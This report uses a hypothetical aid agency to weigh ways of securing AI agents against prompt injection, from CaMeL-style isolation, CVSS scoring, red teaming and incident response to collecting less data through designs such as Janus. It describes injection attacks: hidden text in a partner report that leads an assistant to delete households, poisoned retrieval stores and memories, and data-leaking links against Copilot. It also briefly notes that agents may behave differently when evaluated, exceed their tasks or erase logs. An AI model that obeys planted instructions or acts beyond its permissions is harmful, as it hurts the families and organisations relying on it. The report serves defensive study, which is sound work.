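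The same limit applies when a person acts on what the model writes. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the problems its rule does not solve. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests to prevent data theft, but OpenAI warns on a help page quoted by Willison that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

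Labels can help an agency decide how much to trust a number. Because the software labels the count of 600 as coming only from partner 7, Tamarisk could require a second, independent source to confirm any count before it affects the fund. That would stop a lone clerk, though not one who also controls the second source. If the two counts disagreed, someone would still have to find out which was right.

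### Lost usefulness

Critics argue that organisations buy agents to handle varied work, and that a system which completes half as many tasks is not worth having. Narisetty and colleagues measured this loss for Progent, which checks each of an agent's commands against a list of rules. They ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

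In the same study, the researchers tried to deceive the model that writes Progent's rules by disguising an attack as a harmless and necessary step. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but that may be because the disguise made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The test was small and has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on this kind of defence.

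Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss in exchange for security and recommend agents that do one job well. Such agents suit Tamarisk better than they suit a company that wants one assistant for everything. The agency processes the same kind of report every month, so its developer could write and test a single program. At 400 reports a month, the expense of even 15 times as many model calls would probably matter less than wrongly deleting one village from the data.

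Newer designs may also lose less. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent permissions for one request at a time and checks them outside the model. In its developers' tests, the system reduced attack success in every combination of model and benchmark. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell to zero on both benchmarks, one of which was AgentDojo. Nobody else appears to have repeated these tests yet.

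### Policies that are hard to write

A policy only works if someone has labelled the data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues consider labelling the part that developers have specified least well, and they expect many real deployments to fail there. Most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if an employee pastes a partner's email into her request, the email is treated as trusted too. In the version of FIDES that developers can deploy, unlabelled data also counts as trusted. AgentCap does not yet track where information in an agent's long-term memory came from, so once the assistant saved the clerk's false note that his reports need no second check, it could lose the record that the note came from him.

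Policies can also block legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues report that AgentDyn, which tested Progent and CaMeL on more open-ended tasks, found that policies were hard to assign and blocked too much. Having a language model write the policies, as in Progent, saves labour but gives an attacker another model to deceive.

Tamarisk would not have to invent all its policies. It already has rules about which partner serves which village, who may register a household and who may see phone numbers, because it needed them for human staff. Developers could turn many of these into checks. Unwritten exceptions would be harder, such as letting a partner report for a neighbouring village when a flood has cut the road.

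### Tasks that must act on untrusted text

Isolation works best when the user's request determines all the actions. Some tasks require the agent to read the data before it can know what to do, as when a user asks it to add any meeting proposed in an email to the calendar. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks but only 5% of its office tasks. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled way to tell which can be made secure.

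Developers can partly address this by asking a person to approve the action, having the planner specify in advance which data it will trust, or restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no. A yes-or-no restriction greatly limits what an attacker can send to the planner, but it does not necessarily limit the damage. When Tamarisk's assistant checks whether a partner's report records the death of a household's only adult, a false "yes" would end the cash for the children who live there. Tamarisk could refuse to remove any household on one partner's word, but then it would keep paying some people who had died until someone visited the village.

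## Third view: secure AI with established cybersecurity, adapted where it differs

Checking who may change a record, as CaMeL's policies do, was routine in computer security long before language models. Supporters of the third view think most of AI security consists of such established practices. They would give the work to an organisation's existing security staff and write new rules only where AI behaves differently from other software.

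*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Attacks also pass between AI and other software, so if separate teams protected them, each might see only part of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

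### Familiar failures

Several well-documented incidents fit this view. Meta's chatbot could change the email address on other people's accounts, which was a failure of access control. The add-on that copied outgoing mail reached its victims through an ordinary update, which was a supply-chain failure. EchoLeak succeeded partly because of configuration gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites. Better monitoring might also have helped Meta, such as an alert for a sudden rise in email changes followed by password resets.

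These prominent cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't establish that most AI incidents have familiar causes. EchoLeak also depended on the model following instructions in a stranger's email, which no ordinary mail program would do.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give a hypothetical example of a familiar security mistake in an AI system. A company's support agent looks up customer accounts, and the software checks the agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the software relies on the earlier check, the attacker can use the agent to reach account functions and then the neighbouring billing and refund systems. Security teams already know to prevent this by checking permissions at every request and separating the systems from each other.

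### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The best-known reply to this view comes from David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He noticed that many website security specialists saw prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, an attack they knew how to prevent, and he considers the comparison dangerous.

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose Tamarisk had a web page where staff typed a village's name to see its households. A careless developer might join the typed text to the rest of the command and send the whole to the database. Someone who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could then change what the command did. A parameterised query prevents this:

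```
SELECT name FROM households WHERE village = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command from this line alone. The typed text arrives separately and takes the place of the question mark, where the database can only compare it with village names. If the text contains SQL, the database searches for a village with that name and finds none. This protection works for any text, so the developer doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases.

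A language model has no equivalent of the question mark, because it processes instructions and documents together. David C describes training, filters and markers around outside text as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. He therefore expects organisations to face residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they apply their defences.

David C recommends marking outside text as one way to make attacks harder, so Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* is wrong to report that he thinks such measures are "doomed to failure". He objects to products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and to filters that block known phrases.

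His argument applies to the inside of the model, but developers can build something close to a parameterised query around it. In CaMeL, the planning model's program serves as the template and the partner's report supplies the values. But planted text can still mislead the model that extracts those values. CaMeL's policy checks also make the system less useful, whereas a parameterised query barely affects a website's usefulness.

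David C also fears that companies will face a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection as they add generative AI to most of their software. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. That decline is encouraging, but developers of AI agents lack the kind of complete remedy that web developers could adopt.

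Speaking to Infosecurity Magazine, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam instead compared defending agents to defending an organisation's staff, who can also be confused or talked into things. Security teams have long managed that risk by limiting what each person can do and watching for unusual behaviour. The comparison has limits, because a deceptive wording that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy the same day.

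### Security practice, item by item

| | Ordinary software | Systems built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone cross a security boundary | Disputed when the model misbehaves within its permissions |
| Patching | Corrected code removes the flaw | A patch closes one route, but the model remains open to persuasion |
| Testing and reproduction | The same input usually gives the same result | The same input can give different results, so testers measure rates |
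| Severity | A standard score based on access and damage to information | The same score, which omits how often the attack works |
| Supply chain | Code libraries and their versions | Also models, training data, tool descriptions and retrieved documents |
| Logging | Who did what, and when | Also what the model had read beforehand |
| Containment and reversal | Isolate the machine and restore a backup | Also clear the agent's memory and review its later decisions |

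### Vulnerabilities and patches

Microsoft treats a way of manipulating Copilot as a vulnerability only if it clearly crosses a security boundary, according to TecnetOne's company blog. Security researcher John Russell counts as a vulnerability any behaviour that lets users push the AI beyond its intended limits. Shortly before Microsoft patched Reprompt, he disclosed four problems in Copilot, including a leak of its standing instructions and a way to run commands in its sandbox, a closed-off area for running code. Microsoft closed his cases because they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities, according to the blog HackingPassion.

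Microsoft's rule keeps its engineers from treating every odd answer as an emergency, but it would leave out some attacks that matter to an aid agency. If a broker's web pages got into the document store of Tamarisk's chatbot, the chatbot would retrieve pages it was allowed to read and show them to people who were allowed to see them. Nobody would have crossed a boundary, but applicants would pay the broker for a free service.

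American law defines an incident more broadly than Microsoft defines a vulnerability. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which includes anything that violates an acceptable-use policy or, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity of information. (NSA is the American signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the cybersecurity agency. Since September 2026, an executive order has required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Under that definition, Tamarisk could treat the broker's pages as an incident even if its supplier saw nothing to fix.

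When a supplier does accept a report, it can often patch a hosted AI product faster than ordinary software. In August 2026 Microsoft repaired, on its own servers, another Copilot flaw discovered by Varonis, which also found Reprompt. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a specially made link ran a prompt without the user's consent and sent data out. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack, which Varonis named CoSnitch, combined three vulnerabilities.

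The attack resembled the one Microsoft had patched in January, and TechRadar adds that the technique may also affect other models. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, which covers another Copilot attack, rightly argues that each new guardrail treats a symptom, but ordinary software also suffers the same kinds of flaw year after year. The difference is that a web developer can eliminate SQL injection by rewriting every database command as a parameterised query.

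### Testing and red teaming

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an AI agent may respond differently to identical prompts. This happens because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. It is therefore harder to tell whether a repair has worked than it is with an ordinary program, where an input that causes a crash will usually cause it again.

Suppose a hidden passage gets Tamarisk's assistant to delete records in 5% of runs. The developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and tries the same report 20 times without a deletion. If the new instructions had made no difference, the chance of 20 clean runs would still be

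0.95^20 ≈ 36%

He would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. A new version of the model would mean starting again.

Red teaming, testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, is an established security practice that organisations can adapt to these conditions. Tamarisk and its testers would first agree what they may attack and what counts as success, such as any change to a village the partner does not serve. The testers would work on a copy of the payment list with invented households. They would plant passages in partner reports and run each test many times. They would also vary the agent's tools, its degree of autonomy and whether other agents are present, as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. The developer would then repair what he could, and the testers would repeat the successful attacks after every change to the model, its tools or its instructions.

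Testers can use AI to produce attacks much faster than people can. But the AI may go beyond its task, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise using it this way only where such actions could not harm critical systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners give two reasons to be cautious about good test results: agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and small changes in wording can alter a test's outcome. A red team can show that a system is vulnerable much more conclusively than it can show that the system is secure.

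### Severity scores

Security teams decide what to repair first partly by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) records a score of 7.1 for a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email or file manipulate Copilot's summaries. The score has two parts. The first measures damage to information, here a high loss of confidentiality (0.56) and a low loss of integrity (0.22):

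impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)] ≈ 4.22

The second measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Its four factors reflect that the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no account and requires some action by the user:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The sum, rounded up to the next tenth, is 7.1, which the system labels "high". The score doesn't measure how often the model follows the hidden instructions. Complexity has only two settings, low and high, so an injection that works nine times in ten may receive the same score as one that works once in fifty.

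The score also measures harm to information, and Tamarisk cares most about harm to people. Take the clerk's deletion of forty households. It damages only integrity, though severely, and he needs a partner's account to submit the report. The calculation becomes

6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 5.7

This counts as "medium", so a team that worked strictly in order of score would deal with a leak of office email before an attack that leaves forty families without cash. The scoring system lets an organisation correct for this. If Tamarisk marked the integrity of its payment list as highly important, the score would rise to 7.5. Its supplier can't make that adjustment because it doesn't know what depends on the list.

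### The supply chain

Many security teams ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the team can look up which of its systems contain that component. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using such lists when buying AI agents, keeping a register of trusted components, and letting agents use only approved versions of approved tools.

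The last of these measures would have kept the malicious version of the mail add-on from customers until someone had reviewed it, though the reviewer would still have had to notice the added line of code.

Tool descriptions also need review when agents are used, because they can influence the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format that avoids such language. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool with a name similar to a genuine one. An agent that loads new software while it works may install the imitation without any employee choosing it.

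A bill of materials can identify the model an agent uses, but it won't show whether someone planted 250 poisoned documents in the model's training text. Tamarisk has a better chance of controlling the documents its systems retrieve. It can record who supplied and approved each document and when it last changed, much as developers do with code.

### Logging

An ordinary log at Tamarisk would show when the assistant's account deleted forty households, but an investigator would also need to know that the assistant had just read the clerk's report. David C suggests that organisations may need to record the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. He also recommends responding to failed commands, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. If the payment system refused the deletions from the clerk's first two attempts, an alert could expose him before a third.

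Full records create problems of their own. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that long chains of reasoning and repetitive text make agents' logs enormous and useful signals hard to find. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop said that investigators want to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but that these may contain sensitive information. At Tamarisk, a complete log would give thieves a second copy of families' names, deaths and movements to steal. The agency already stores its partners' reports, so the log could point to the exact version of each report instead of repeating its text.

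An agent with broad permissions might also erase evidence. In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider asks an agent to clear the firewall logs while it installs software updates, and the agent complies because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to their logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

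### Containing and reversing an incident

When malicious software infects a laptop, a security team can disconnect the machine, erase it and restore a backup. Recovery is more complicated when an attack alters an AI agent's memory. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked, the instructions were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Someone would have to find and delete that memory, then reconsider whatever the assistant had recommended in the meantime.

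At Tamarisk, staff would first disable the assistant's account. Restoring last month's payment list would bring back the forty households, but it would also erase the record of every genuine birth, death and move since. If the log linked each change to a report, staff could reverse only the changes that came from the clerk's report. They could also pay the missing cash late, but the households would already have gone a month with too little food.

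Responders would also have to determine the type of incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, in breach of the operator's limits. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the clerk's deletion would not be a control incident. It would be one if the assistant had deleted the same households on its own while correcting the spelling of names. The payment list would look the same in both cases, and responders could tell them apart only with a record of what the assistant had read.

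The same practices cover restarting an agent after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires. Before switching the agent back on, they should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. A small agency that rents its model can't preserve it, so it would depend on the supplier for that evidence.

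### What the main frameworks require

Three of the best-known frameworks are catalogues of attacks, which give security teams a common vocabulary but do not require them to do anything. NIST finalized its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, on 24 March 2025, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the taxonomy's thoroughness but find it repetitive. Because it sorts attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's aim, it lists model poisoning under three codes.

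ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, is modelled on ATT&CK, which security teams already use as a catalogue of intruders' methods. ATLAS divides attacks into goals and techniques and links them to documented cases. It lists poisoning retrieval stores as a technique, so a team could use it when considering the attack on Tamarisk's chatbot.

The third catalogue, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, comes from OWASP, an organisation known for its list of common website flaws. It ranks prompt injection first. Kiribuchi and colleagues consider the catalogue clear and practical but say it gives little insight into attackers' capabilities.

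ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which the agencies include in their further reading but do not take into account in their warning.

NIST is still developing two more practical documents. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. After a preliminary draft, NIST planned to publish a fuller one in 2026, but in November the web page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

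The second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls that suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, for assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. As of 20 October 2026, NIST had announced only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026.

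Organisations that want a standard now can use the baseline security requirements for AI from ETSI, a European standards body. David C linked his advice to one version, TS 104 223. He recommends teaching developers and managers about prompt injection, using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, making injection harder and monitoring for attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners list a later version, the European standard EN 304 223.

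ASD's ACSC and its partners published guidance on reducing the risks of AI agents in May 2026, and NIST, NSA and CISA published their own practices in October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce these risks, although the May guidance came earlier. The October practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so the May guidance is more useful to a buyer. It recommends giving every agent its own identity, extending its autonomy in stages and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

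The May guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Tamarisk's assistant handles personal data and in practice determines whether families stay on the payment list. An agency that followed this advice literally would remove the assistant's permission to edit the list.

Later in October, NIST published ten principles for agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it and limit it to minimal access that expires and can be revoked by its owner. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. NIST also plans to update its main incident response guide. MeriTalk reports that one part may cover attacks on AI systems and another may cover misuse and malfunction, but that NIST has set no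 deadlines.

### Do the frameworks reduce incidents?

ASD's ACSC and its partners give no figures on whether organisations that follow their advice suffer fewer incidents, and they describe the relevant standards as immature. Such figures would be hard to interpret because early adopters of a framework probably already have larger security teams, and may record more incidents just because they look for them. A fair comparison would need similar organisations that counted incidents in the same way before and after adoption.

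There is better evidence for individual measures than for whole frameworks. In a laboratory test, CaMeL's policy checks stopped the few attacks that got past the rest of its design. The history of SQL injection suggests that safe defaults in developers' everyday tools can almost eliminate a class of attack. Neither example shows that working through a whole framework makes an organisation safer.

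### A security review of Tamarisk

Suppose Tamarisk hired a consultant for an ordinary security review. She would start by listing its systems, accounts and permissions, and would find that the assistant can delete any household in the district, although each report concerns only a few villages. She would see that the log doesn't link deletions to reports. She might also discover that two former employees can still edit the published guidance and so change the chatbot's answers. At the pay point, she would ask why cashiers can record a fingerprint as unreadable and pay without a second signature.

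Her training would determine whether she found the risk of prompt injection. A reviewer who thought of partner reports only as files would scan them for malicious software, find none and move on. Even so, her advice to narrow the assistant's permissions would limit the damage from an attack she had not considered.

She would probably miss people gaming the eligibility score. The firewood seller can qualify by giving a false answer even though the software adds up the points correctly, only authorised interviewers enter the answers, and nobody has tampered with the records. MeriTalk similarly notes, in discussing incident response, that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs and unsafe decisions. NIST's outline for predictive AI (2026) covers the kind of system closest to Tamarisk's score. But the overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and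 availability of information, and a control can confirm who entered an answer without showing whether it is true.

Colombia's altered poverty scores show where security monitoring could help and where it would fall short. An alert for unusual activity should have caught the municipality that recorded 45,000 interviews in one day. But the national excess of scores just below the cut-off of 47 was spread over many places and years, and authorised officials had entered much of the data. To recognise that pattern, an analyst had to know what families gained by scoring below the cut-off and how the scores would have looked without cheating. Tamarisk's consultant would need similar knowledge from someone in the aid programme, who could tell her that denying paid work adds three points.

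## Fourth view: collect less data and give AI fewer decisions

Tamarisk's consultant assumed the agency would keep its four AI systems and its store of personal records. Supporters of the fourth view would first ask whether the agency needs them. A hidden passage can't make an assistant leak phone numbers it can't reach, or delete households if only staff can delete them. Holding less data reduces *L* in the expected loss *NpL*, and keeping AI out of a decision prevents attackers from causing a loss by manipulating AI to change that decision.

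Data-protection staff and digital-rights groups hold this view, and some security officials accept part of it. ASD's ACSC and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Stolen and captured records

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps people in armed conflicts, discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people. The ICRC (2022) calls the attack sophisticated, but the hackers got in through a common kind of weakness. They exploited an unpatched critical flaw in an authentication module, according to an ICRC update that Dissent (2022) reposted in *Cyber-attack on ICRC*.

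The records came from Restoring Family Links, a programme for relatives who have lost contact. According to The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022), the records included the names, locations and contact details of missing people, their families and detainees. An early ICRC news release reported no sign that anyone had leaked the data and no indication of who the attackers were.

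A patch might have prevented the theft, so supporters of the third view could cite this case too. But a patch fixes only one flaw, and an intruder who finds another could still steal the records. Records are safe from every intruder only if an agency never collected them or has deleted them. The ICRC could apply this only in part, because it has to record missing people's names to search for them.

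Criminals can use such details, including those exposed in the June 2026 cyberattack on WFP, to impersonate a family or the agency.

A leak of biometric records is harder to recover from, because people can't change their fingerprints as they can a phone number. When the Taliban took control of Afghanistan in 2021, they obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) says the Taliban used the data to find out which civilians had a connection to that army. *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) mentions only concerns that the Taliban could use such data against political opponents. Both papers cite the same Human Rights Watch report. An aid agency that evacuated in a hurry could leave the same kind of data behind.

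A biometric database can also cause problems while the agency is still there. Wang and colleagues cite a dispute in Yemen between WFP and the Houthi authorities over who would use and control recipients' biometric data. An agency without such a database has no biometric data to hand over.

### Finding duplicates without a fingerprint database

According to Wang and colleagues, the ICRC's biometrics policy treats central storage as highly risky and requires the organisation to store biometric data on a device the recipient holds, such as a card, whenever possible. At a pay point, the card can compare the stored fingerprint with the finger on the sensor, so the agency needs no copy.

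Deduplication does not work this way, because someone who wants to register twice won't show the first card. The usual alternatives are identity papers and the word of local representatives. But people lose their papers when they flee, some governments refuse to issue them to certain groups, and a village elder can't remember everyone who registered last year.

Janus is a design for deduplication that researchers developed with the ICRC, three of whose staff are among the paper's authors. EdalatNejad and colleagues set it several requirements:

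- It must reveal only whether the applicant has already registered, and must rarely mistake a new person for an old one.
- It must add each new person at once, so that a second attempt on the same day fails.
- An intruder who breaks into one of its computers must learn nothing about recipients, and an armed group that captures a registration station must not be able to keep using it.
- The protection must last 20 to 30 years.
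- It must run on ordinary computers with limited network connections.

To meet these requirements, Janus divides the work between two sites. The registration station, in a local branch, takes the applicant's fingerprints or iris scans. The biometric provider, a computer at headquarters or in a regional delegation, holds something the station needs to complete the check. The two run a joint calculation, and the station receives only a yes or a no. If the answer is no and staff accept the applicant, Janus adds the new data in protected form. The station then deletes the original reading.

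The simplest of the three versions splits each person's data into two parts. If a fingerprint's numerical code were 1011, the station would generate a random part, such as 0110, and send the provider 1101. The original code has a 1 wherever the two parts differ, so the parts together reproduce it, but either one alone is only a random string. A cryptographic method called secure computation then lets the two sites compare a new fingerprint with all the stored ones without showing each other their parts. The sites also periodically change both parts by the same random amount, so an intruder who steals one part in March and the other in May can't use them to recover the code.

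| Version | Where the biometric data is | Cost of one check in the tests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | A random-looking part at each site | 52 seconds and 2.36 GiB, against 1,000 people | Too slow for 10,000 people |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted at the station, with the key at the provider | 4.4 seconds and 155 MiB, against about 8,000 people | Heavy use of the network |
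| Trusted hardware | Inside a protected part of the station's processor | Under 0.05 seconds and 1 KiB, against about 8,000 people | Researchers have extracted secrets from such processors |

The first two rows show the resources needed to check four fingerprints. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so the station can measure how similar two fingerprints are without decrypting the stored one. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend this version for large programmes and secret sharing for small ones.

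They consider a check suitable for in-person registration if it takes less than a minute, but the 4.4 seconds cover only the computation. Transferring 155 MiB over a connection of 5 megabits per second would take more than four minutes, so a station that registered 100 people a day would spend over seven hours sending data. Scanning two irises instead cuts the data to 56 MiB, which would take about a minute and a half to transfer at that speed, but raises computing time to 40 seconds.

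### What Janus has to trust

The registration station handles each applicant's biometric data in readable form before deleting it, so malicious software there could copy new fingerprints as people give them. Janus also assumes that both sites follow the procedure and do not combine what they hold. EdalatNejad and colleagues think the ICRC can meet this condition because its headquarters, delegations and local branches are largely independent and have separate computer systems. Tamarisk has one small office, so it would need another organisation to act as the provider.

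If an armed group captured the station, headquarters could stop it from running checks by shutting down the provider. But until headquarters learned of the capture, the group could bring people to the sensor one at a time to find out who had registered for aid. In some conflicts, one positive result would be enough to endanger a person.

Janus suits programmes of about 10,000 people. A typical ICRC programme has 1,000 to 10,000 recipients, though a few have up to 100,000. WFP, by contrast, compares photographs across millions of records.

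### Honest applicants flagged as duplicates

Privacy does not make fingerprint matching more accurate. With Janus too, the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged rises as the register grows. The table again assumes that the comparisons are independent.

| False-match rate per comparison | New applicants wrongly flagged, 10,000 enrolled | New applicants wrongly flagged, 100,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|
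| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |

According to EdalatNejad and colleagues, typical error rates for a single fingerprint, iris or face lie between 0.01% and 5%. Even the best of these corresponds to the table's first row, so one fingerprint is useless for deduplicating a large register. Their solution is to take several samples and flag an applicant only if all of them match the same earlier person. Four fingers that each match wrongly 1% of the time give a combined rate of

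0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

At that rate, Janus would wrongly flag one new applicant in 10,000. This figure is a calculation, since the researchers tested speed on random data and did not measure error rates on real people. It also assumes that a false match on one finger doesn't make a false match on another more likely.

Requiring more matches also lets more duplicates through. If each finger failed to match its owner's earlier print 2% of the time, the four-finger check could miss up to 8% of people who registered twice. Someone trying to evade the check would need to spoil only one finger. EdalatNejad and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to refuse a person who needs aid than to let someone cheat.

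Suppose Tamarisk had 10,000 people enrolled, and 20 of its next 1,000 applicants were trying to register again. A system that caught 19 of them would also flag about 10 honest people at a false-match rate of one in a million, or about 93 at one in 100,000. At the higher rate, five out of six flagged applicants would be innocent. While enrolling the first 10,000 people, the agency would already have wrongly flagged about 50 of them at the lower rate and about 480 at the higher.

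With an ordinary database, staff could open the earlier record and see that it belonged to a woman thirty years older. Janus hides which record matched, so staff can't make that comparison, and the applicant can't point out the mistake. EdalatNejad and colleagues leave the agency to decide what to do after a match. Tamarisk would need another way to clear people, such as asking neighbours, which would bring back some of the delay and exposure that Janus was meant to avoid.

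### Paying households without tracking them

Janus deals with registration. Wang and colleagues, who also worked with the ICRC, designed a way to hand out goods afterwards without recording which family collected what. According to their study, most ICRC distribution still runs on paper. Paper vouchers are easy to fake, and anyone who obtains a paper list learns every name on it.

In their system, each household receives a smart card holding its entitlement and a secret key *k*. In month *e*, the card calculates a tag,

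tag = *F*(*k*, *e*)

where *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. If two members of a family each bring a card in the same month, both cards produce the same tag and the distribution station refuses the second request. The next month's tag looks unrelated, so the station can't use the tags to follow the family over time.

An auditor still needs to check that the station did not steal food. For each handover, the card signs a sealed version of the quantity,

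*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*

where *m* is the number of bags, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values. When the station multiplies the sealed quantities together, the exponents add up. Three families that received 5, 3 and 4 bags give

*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ = *g*^12 × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)

The station reveals the total of 12 and the sum of the random numbers, which lets the auditor check the total without learning what any one family received. If 20 bags have left the warehouse, the station has to account for the other eight. It can't invent another family, because it can't produce a card's signature. A handover in the prototype took less than five seconds with 512 cancelled cards to check against.

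The design relies on an honest registration station. A Tamarisk employee who registered ten invented households could use their cards to collect aid at the distribution station, and the audit would not detect the fraud. The audit also can't detect families passing goods to each other, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, no digital check can detect whether a recipient is handing over her aid under threat. Multiple distribution stations must exchange their lists of tags or assign each household to one station.

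*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to shops, with a smart card that lets people spend a fixed budget at different vendors. The Wang and EdalatNejad teams each built and timed prototypes, but neither paper reports using one in an aid programme. Heat, broken card readers and long queues could cause problems that did not arise in the laboratory.

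### Signpost AI's limits

An agency can also use AI but keep it away from the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, as the International Rescue Committee does with Signpost AI. The chatbot's vetted sources are maps of local services and almost 30,000 articles Signpost has written.

Vetting is a continuing job. Staff would have to check about 120 articles every working day to review 30,000 once a year, and even then a clinic could close the week after someone checked its entry.

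In its FAQ on generative AI, Signpost judged AI chatbots insufficient for the complex needs of the people it serves and said it did not know whether it could fully ensure that the chatbots' answers would do no harm. It has nevertheless run pilots in Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a page published by the project's funder, data.org, reports that the project served 9,202 people, added eight languages and kept the system running 99% of the time. The page gives no figures on wrong answers or harm, so it doesn't show whether the limits kept anyone safe.

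It can also be hard to tell which questions are low-risk. In a divided town, a wrong answer to even a routine question like "Where is the nearest registration office?" could send a family through a checkpoint. Staff who know the area can recognise this risk, but headquarters may write a single rule for such questions that applies everywhere.

The Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) built a prototype chatbot to give asylum seekers legal guidance in several languages, drawing on a decade of work with the organisation Refugee Rights Turkey. Few people would call this use low-risk, because a wrong answer could make someone miss an appeal deadline, and they may not get another chance. The organisation saw potential benefits, but its concerns included factual errors, bias and privacy.

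### What Tamarisk would give up

Tamarisk would remove the assistant's permission to edit the payment list and have staff enter partners' changes. At six minutes for each of 400 monthly reports, this would take 40 hours a month, about a quarter of one person's working time. The bribed clerk's white text on a white background would have no effect because staff reading the report would never see it, but he could still enter a false death in the visible table.

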